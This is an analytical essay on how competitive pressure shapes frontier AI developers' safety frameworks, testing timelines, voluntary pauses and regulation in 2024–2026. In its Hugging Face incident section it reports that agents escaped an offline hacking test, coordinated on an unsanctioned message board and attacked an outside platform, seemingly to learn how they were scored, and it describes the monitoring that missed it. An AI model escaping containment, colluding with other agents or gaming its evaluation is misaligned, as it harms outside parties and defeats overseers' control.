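Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe what they will do when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability measured by testing. At that threshold, the company may not train the model further or release it without matching safeguards. The frameworks are largely voluntary, so a company can change its own when rivals press ahead.

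In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety promise it had made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

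Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

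Anthropic cited competition as a reason for giving up its best-known pledge, and this is fairly credible because the reversal embarrassed the company. Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that it had hoped for, and executives may find it easier to blame rivals than to admit that they want the revenue. The change shows that Anthropic dropped a promise, but it doesn't show that the company went on to test any particular model less.

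Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when rivals were ahead and it had a lot to lose by pausing, which is when such a promise is most useful. One board member defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he knew he would be tempted to steer towards the Sirens.

Anthropic now relies more on published risk reports and outside reviews, and keeps a separate appendix of commitments that concern competitors. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more between February and July 2026. Frequent revision helps the rules keep up with the technology, but rules that the company can rewrite every few weeks do not bind it tightly.

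In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

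A sensible argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one company's model prevent less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from another's. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI also made no matching promise to tighten its rules when a competitor did, whereas players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han were more likely to be careful after a rival had been careful. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

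Some of OpenAI's practices now have a legal basis. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European requirements. A company can't abandon a legal duty because a competitor has ignored it, but it can still relax practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI has also since tightened some rules. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but only after its agents had attacked other companies.

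### Testing times and release dates

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after squeezing its safety tests into one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. An insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said the team had completed every test, but on a compressed timeline, which was "just not the best way to do it". He had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, the Sun Journal reported.

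The party is good evidence that the date was fixed but little evidence of why OpenAI chose it. The company presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which makes rivalry a likely reason. A company without competitors might still fix a date for its customers or investors.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing to stay ahead of rival labs, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The newspaper attributed this motive to OpenAI, which did not state it. A shorter testing period can also reflect faster testing rather than less testing. OpenAI's framework of the same month relies on automated tests supported by in-depth reviews, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Automation could save a lot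 of time on routine checks, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

Safety reports have also appeared late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and risks, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but until it is published, people are using a model whose tests outsiders can't check.

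Releases have become much more frequent since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, the fourth being Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The models came out a little over two weeks apart on average, but Google may have tested each one for longer than that, because it can test several models at once and related models can share some results. To learn whether rivalry shortened the testing, an investigator would need to know when the tests of each model began and ended, and what the testers had planned before anyone set the release date.

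### A study of four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, the business scholar Frimpong (2026) looked for a common pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to describe a company whose people and procedures for ethical oversight have little effect on its decisions. He distinguishes this from "ethics washing", which is adopting ethical language mainly to improve a company's image.

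Frimpong read public documents, including company policies, staff statements and news reports. He sorted the evidence under five headings: the oversight that existed, its authority, the competitive pressure, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and the outcome. He concludes that all four companies had visible oversight, but that it had less authority than it appeared to have. None of them openly rejected ethics, but pressure to deploy left less time for review, and responsibility was often split between legal, engineering, policy and product teams.

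The cases support this unevenly. Frimpong cites the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI and the company's 2023 leadership crisis. He also cites Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but these happened in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current race. He acknowledges that Meta's troubles with misinformation and content moderation also began before generative AI. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet he takes this as a sign that even well-developed oversight is at risk. If both conflict and its absence count as support, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

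A bigger problem is that Frimpong selected only companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics or governance. The study includes no companies under little pressure for comparison. Frimpong notes that he coded the documents alone and had no interviews or internal records. His study is useful for describing how oversight can lose its influence inside a company, but it can't establish that competition is the reason.

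### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working alone and offline on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

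METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers studied what the agents did but did not examine how OpenAI's managers had prepared for the tests. Their findings therefore establish that the harm was real and that no human directed it, but provide little evidence about whether competition was to blame.

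OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. When agents caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant those earlier signs were, and OpenAI resumed the tests within days. It already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI blames its training methods, gaps in its safeguards and poor escalation of warnings, and does not mention competition.

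Some OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier. Two of them wrote in emails that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

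This is the strongest evidence that haste contributed to the incident, because the executives cited the schedule when someone asked for more care. But the schedule may have had causes other than competition. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, a post that reproduces the opening of the article, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) blames greed, which might make a company hurry even without a rival. The security specialist Joshua Saxe thinks that OpenAI grew extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its systems, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Saxe was judging from outside the company, and OpenAI's spokesman replied that it takes every safety report seriously.

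There are three reasons to doubt that competition explains most of what happened. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack, so no launch date depended on it directly. Some staff were worried about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when OpenAI had far less commercial competition, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, blames the company's habit of releasing products and fixing whatever goes wrong. In an essay he wrote after resigning, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he said that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures".

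Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Competition could explain this, but so could a shared technical problem, since all four companies train similar agents that nobody yet knows how to contain reliably. Competition is a plausible reason why OpenAI did not pay for more monitoring sooner, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI would have avoided the incident without rivals.

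### Spending that sets the pace in advance

Data centres take years to plan and build, so a developer partly commits to its future pace when it signs the contracts. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

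A company that had to pay such a sum evenly over ten years would owe about $245 million a day. If it held back a new model for three months, it would pay about $22 billion in that time without any income from the model. Everyone in the company would know what a delay costs, so the safety team would be under pressure to hurry even if nobody ordered it to.

Spread over ten years, the commitments would cost about a third more each year than Anthropic's current revenue, before the company paid for anything else. A developer that relies on stronger models for the growth it needs has a powerful reason to keep producing them. The commitments don't make any particular release necessary, though, because the same computers can serve existing models or run safety tests, and a company may be able to sell spare capacity or renegotiate. The pressure comes partly from the pursuit of profit and would remain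 even without rivals. Competition probably increased it, since a company that expects its rivals to buy up scarce chips and electricity has reason to reserve more of both.

Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Basu reported that a leaked draft of its prospectus had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every conceivable danger in such documents, partly to keep investors from later suing them for hiding one. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what the directors believe, but it does mean that the buyers knew of the danger and invested anyway.

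Investors who bought Anthropic's stock got almost no control over the company. A trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects a majority of the board, and a single share held for the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The board could therefore delay a model without fear of these investors voting it out. The company would still have to pay its suppliers, and if the delay lowered the share price, it would be harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid partly in stock.

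OpenAI has put off its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. If he meant it, he thinks a listing would put pressure on safety. But private investors want returns too, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

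Preparing to go public may already have affected OpenAI's safety work. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The article connects the change with a wish to look lean before going public. It also gives a better reason, that people may assess a danger more effectively when they sit beside the engineers who build the system. The timing alone can't show which of these reasons mattered.

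### Releases that developers held back

Developers sometimes give up a competitive advantage for safety, so competition is not simply a race to the bottom. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking, and offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, supports Anthropic's concern, finding that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

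Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else while it had a model that rivals could not match. It could best afford to give up those sales then, which fits the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that a big lead makes a developer safer. The restriction was also short. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction also did not stop Anthropic from using Mythos itself or building its successors. A cynic could add that announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is very effective advertising.

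OpenAI gave up more when it held back in August 2026. According to thezvi's *What Happened*, it delayed its Astra model, reportedly only about a week before the planned release, and withdrew it from some internal uses because its hacking ability might be at the critical level. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It did this despite strong rivals in the market, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But it acted after a public disaster, when another break-in could have hurt it far more than a late launch. AI safety experts had already suggested that the July models might have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

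Safety can also help a company sell its products. Without the safeguards in Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to keep restricting a valuable product or risk selling it to criminals. These commercial incentives are strongest where customers and the public can see the results. OpenAI's findings after the July incident suggest how much this visibility matters. Its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. OpenAI had given customers that protection but left it out of its internal tests, where the people at risk were outsiders who weren't its customers.

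## Developers' attempts to slow down in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI delayed Astra, but each decision applied to a single model. From July 2026, developers and their staff also tried to slow AI development itself. No law required them to, so these attempts test whether people who want advanced AI soon can voluntarily slow down.

### The staff letter and OpenAI's two pauses

Employees of several rival companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. On the first day 1,134 people signed it, including staff at smaller developers such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wanted the American government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier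 of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day, thezvi reported.

The signatories made no commitments about their own work, so outsiders had nothing to verify and no company lost sales. But each company learned from the letter that many of its rivals' staff wanted the option to slow down. That information was useful because, in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down if it expects its rival to do the same.

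OpenAI went further and paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

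OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That is plausible, since idle researchers and computers are expensive, but outsiders can't judge how much the company gave up without a figure. They can see when a company releases a model but not whether it has stopped a training run, so the evidence for both pauses is mostly OpenAI's own account.

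Both pauses also followed failures. A company that has just lost control of a model needs to repair its systems whether or not it wants to slow the industry down. The pauses show that OpenAI would interrupt its work in an emergency, but they are weak evidence that it would do so before one.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had changed his mind because of recursive self-improvement, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack, which he saw as a warning for every developer. He gave no calculation, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

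His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners with employee-like access, a permanent place inside the company. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
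3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes the other steps easier to verify but doesn't slow development. It had not yet promised to wait, though an evaluator could confirm that a company had kept such a promise.

Anthropic did carry out that first step. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, which published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The findings are useful to the public, but they do not prove that METR will publish news that hurts the company, because in the month of a stock market flotation, a report of such fast improvement may please investors as much as it worries safety researchers.

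### A "morally binding" accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his new term for AI, with the companies on 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause. The executives at the meeting included Amodei, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Huang's position differs from the others' because Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and earns more when they train more.

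The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions internal controls, audits and board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of writing the terms into law later. Until then, the accord is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord.

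Several fierce competitors publicly accepted the same kinds of checks under the accord, and Amodei welcomed the accord for recommending steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. But careful auditing doesn't necessarily slow development, since a company could pass every audit and start its next training run immediately.

### Two essays on 30 November

Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a federal law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

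He also announced steps Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches.

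Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of goodwill than OpenAI's pauses, because no accident forced it. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

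The actual loss may be smaller. Anthropic can use the computers for other work in the meantime, and a later start may not delay the finished model by as much. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November. The embedded evaluators might find out if Anthropic lets them see its earlier plans. Amodei also said that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests the company put the time to use, but it is hard to judge how much the fixes mattered without knowing how serious the issues were.

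The shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below the offer price of $83 the week before, The Straits Times reported. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's rise can't show that investors approve of delay, but it is evidence against the idea that they would immediately punish any delay.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman. It defends competition as a source of progress and choice, but proposes that developers share limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control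 over its future.

They suggest measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it one in four would score 4, so lower is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity takes little computation, but it has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

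The proposal's bigger gap, as Constantin points out, is that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This overstates the problem with the principle, since a limit that can rise still stops a developer who hasn't met the conditions for raising it. But until someone sets the first limit, the proposal does not restrict OpenAI.

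### How much a 14-day wait delays

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, which it may lengthen. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes a law requiring every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his own company now does. A government agency could extend that wait.

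In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) suggests that waiting 14 days per model generation would slow development very little. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If Anthropic goes through six more generations of models after recursive self-improvement takes off and before it can no longer stop its AI, waiting 14 days each time would postpone that loss of control by 84 days. Häggström thinks even six generations may be optimistic.

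By the same arithmetic, the wait that Amodei wants the law to require comes to 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra "year or two" he hopes for. The 14-day version falls far short of that.

Häggström's figure of 84 days is also too high, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one, then in a wait of w days they do work that would take w/s days with the new model. The wait therefore sets them back by w × (1 − 1/s) days. The speeds in this table are illustrative.

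| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Setback from 14 days | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period of this kind has little effect on the pace of development while AI helps researchers only modestly. It slows development most when each model would greatly speed up work on the next, which is when Amodei thinks a speed limit is needed. The idea is therefore sensible, and Häggström's complaint is best directed at the number of days.

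The promise also lets Anthropic judge which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, unless the evaluators object. A developer could get around such a rule by using a partly trained model for research before the 14 days begin.

Häggström's deeper objection is to the condition, because he believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Alexander has argued against SURA, and Buterin and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have criticised Alexander's argument.

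The usual objection to a developer stopping alone is that it would achieve little. According to Fudan University's summary of a report on a coordinated pause, a laboratory that did so would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims. Axios reported that Anthropic's proposal in June, the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a pause mechanism, was for a global one. Gan's model gives the objection some support, because rivals slow down only partly when one developer slows down. But even a partial slowdown has some value, and a leading company that closed its research programme would also send a much stronger warning than another essay would. Neither side knows whether that warning would move governments to act. People who think catastrophe is more likely on the present course have more reason to take the gamble.

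In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, sees a weakness in Amodei's reasoning. Amodei says that Anthropic can best set an example from the front, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the "race to the top" works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could lose some of its lead and still have influence.

### Who should set the pace

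Karpf objects that companies should not be deciding this. He expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way, and he doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. He argues that if Anthropic's investors fund evaluators at top engineers' salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check, and that if they earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. He also quotes a critic who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

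The salary problem is real, and paying evaluators through a government levy on all developers would help solve it. Karpf's other charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, fits the September essay better than the November one. In the November essay, Amodei asks for a law that a government agency would administer. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But the five principles resemble what Anthropic already does, so rivals would have to change more than Anthropic would.

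People who want faster AI, however, take the same events as evidence that self-policing may be enough, since Anthropic can delay a model and OpenAI can stop its training without any law requiring it. Sacks made a version of this argument in his reply to Amodei and Altman.

Amodei describes how competition for recruits might spread responsible practices between companies. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account and he gives no figures, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Even if the account is accurate, it explains only the spread of practices that burden a company less than losing a few recruits would. A 90-day wait may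 be a far greater burden, and Amodei, who has the most faith in the mechanism, is asking for a law.

### Do the companies gain from slowing down?

A general slowdown would preserve the companies' ranking, which suits whoever is in front. Amodei came close to saying this in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a company trying to catch up could read it as a threat.

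In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown could be the financial strain of their enormous spending. If every developer trained its next model later, each could put off the cost without falling behind. Wimbish and Dayen also point to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up an organisation to write their own standards, which they call "cartelization".

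These explanations predict different behavior than sincere concern does. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would call for a rule binding all developers and give up nothing on its own. Anthropic has called for such a rule, but it has also delayed pretraining and held back releases while its rivals were free to continue. A company short of cash would be expected to cut spending and keep selling. Anthropic instead moved engineers to safety work and postponed products that could have earned money, soon after raising about $81 billion from investors. Its huge computing commitments make such postponements harder to afford.

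The charge that Anthropic acted out of financial strain therefore doesn't fit its conduct in November well. The charge is harder to dismiss for the calls in September, when the company still had its shares to sell and OpenAI had just postponed its own listing. Self-interest and sincere fear can support the same rule, so legislators can judge the rule without deciding which motive is stronger. They can ask whether a smaller company could afford to comply and whether the rule would reduce the danger.

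### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release products later is close to the standard example of such a restraint, because customers get improvements later than they would under competition. Rivals are allowed to decide independently to wait, but if they promise each other to wait, they may face prosecution and lawsuits for three times the damage.

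A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, and the Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. Developers who told a judge that racing was too dangerous would be making much the same argument. Common technical standards are usually easier to defend than a common timetable, so rivals could probably agree on a test for dangerous abilities with less legal risk than on a date before which none of them would train a new model.

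A developer is therefore legally safest when it slows down alone, which is also when slowing down has the highest commercial cost. A firm promise from its rivals to slow down too would reduce that cost but increase the legal risk. The lawsuit accusing four developers of such an agreement shows that the risk is real. This trade-off explains why Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. It also partly answers Sacks, whose advice to slow down at will works only for companies acting separately.

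Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, but it would have to exclude agreements on prices or customers to avoid protecting an ordinary cartel. Congress could also impose the same waiting period on every developer. The companies would then not need an agreement among themselves, and they can legally lobby for such a rule together.

### How far goodwill went

Developers held back voluntarily in 2026, and Anthropic did so without an accident forcing it to. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, none of them would have. But the measures were short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks safety researchers need. They included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, an 11-day pause in frontier training, a six-week delay before a training run, and a 14-day wait before a new model may help with research.

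Amodei gave both figures in the same essay, so the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 suggests how far Anthropic will go alone toward the restraint he thinks wise. The Straits Times attributed the gap to the pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. But Amodei calls the shorter wait a first small step, and a company might reasonably try a two-week wait before adopting a three-month one. If that is the reason, Anthropic would probably lengthen the wait even if its rivals don't adopt one.

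Rivals have not all slowed down. Constantin reported that, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. Anthropic has promised to delay its next model beyond January if it is still not satisfied with the model's safety and security. Keeping that promise would be much harder, and much better evidence of goodwill, if a competitor had released a stronger model by then.

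## How the pressure acts on regulation

Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait and asked for a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Such a law would face opposition from people who want AI sooner. In the United States, they have tried to repeal safety rules, stop states from writing new ones and defeat candidates who support such rules. They had the most success where a president or governor could act alone and the least where they needed many votes in public.

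### Orders from the White House

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed a new order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. He told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI.

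This is the clearest case of a safety rule being removed for the sake of speed, because Trump gave the motive in the order's title. The rule was modest, though, since developers had to tell the government about their tests but could release a model regardless of the results.

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal actions. The Brennan Center (2025) said they were largely meant to help the industry through deregulation, infrastructure and international dominance, and criticized the plan for sidestepping safety. That criticism is slightly unfair, since the plan also backed research on controlling AI models and government testing of frontier models for national security threats. But it imposed no safety duties on developers. It also advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when allocating federal money, which gave states a reason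 to keep their rules light.

### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then tried to save it by shortening it to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

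Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the Senate vote to remove it suggests. Ted Cruz, its chief sponsor in the Senate, voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Still, the measure could not win a majority in a Republican-controlled Senate, even with the support of the White House and much of the industry. Republican governors and state legislators had objected to losing their powers, and child-safety groups feared losing laws that protect children online.

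After the Senate refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do it by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband grants from states whose laws his officials judged too burdensome. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

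In a March 2026 framework, the White House therefore asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The voluntary testing order followed in June. By the end of the year, the leading proposals in Congress looked very different.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | None |
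| December 2025 | Trump's order | Lawsuits and lost grants | None |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress would override burdensome laws | No new regulator |
| June 2026 | Trahan and Obernolte's draft | Three-year override of laws on AI development | A federal framework for AI |
| December 2026 | Three bills in Congress | Stronger state laws stay in force | A regulator that can block dangerous models |

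Different people wrote these proposals, so the table doesn't show that Trump or his advisers changed their minds. Trahan did move away from the June draft that Roll Call described, and her revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The change may have lost her some Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

### The argument for one light federal rule

The case for preemption is stronger than its opponents usually admit. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build another for each state, so in practice the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. California has about one in nine Americans, and if its legislature banned a model, people in other states would lose it too without having had a vote.

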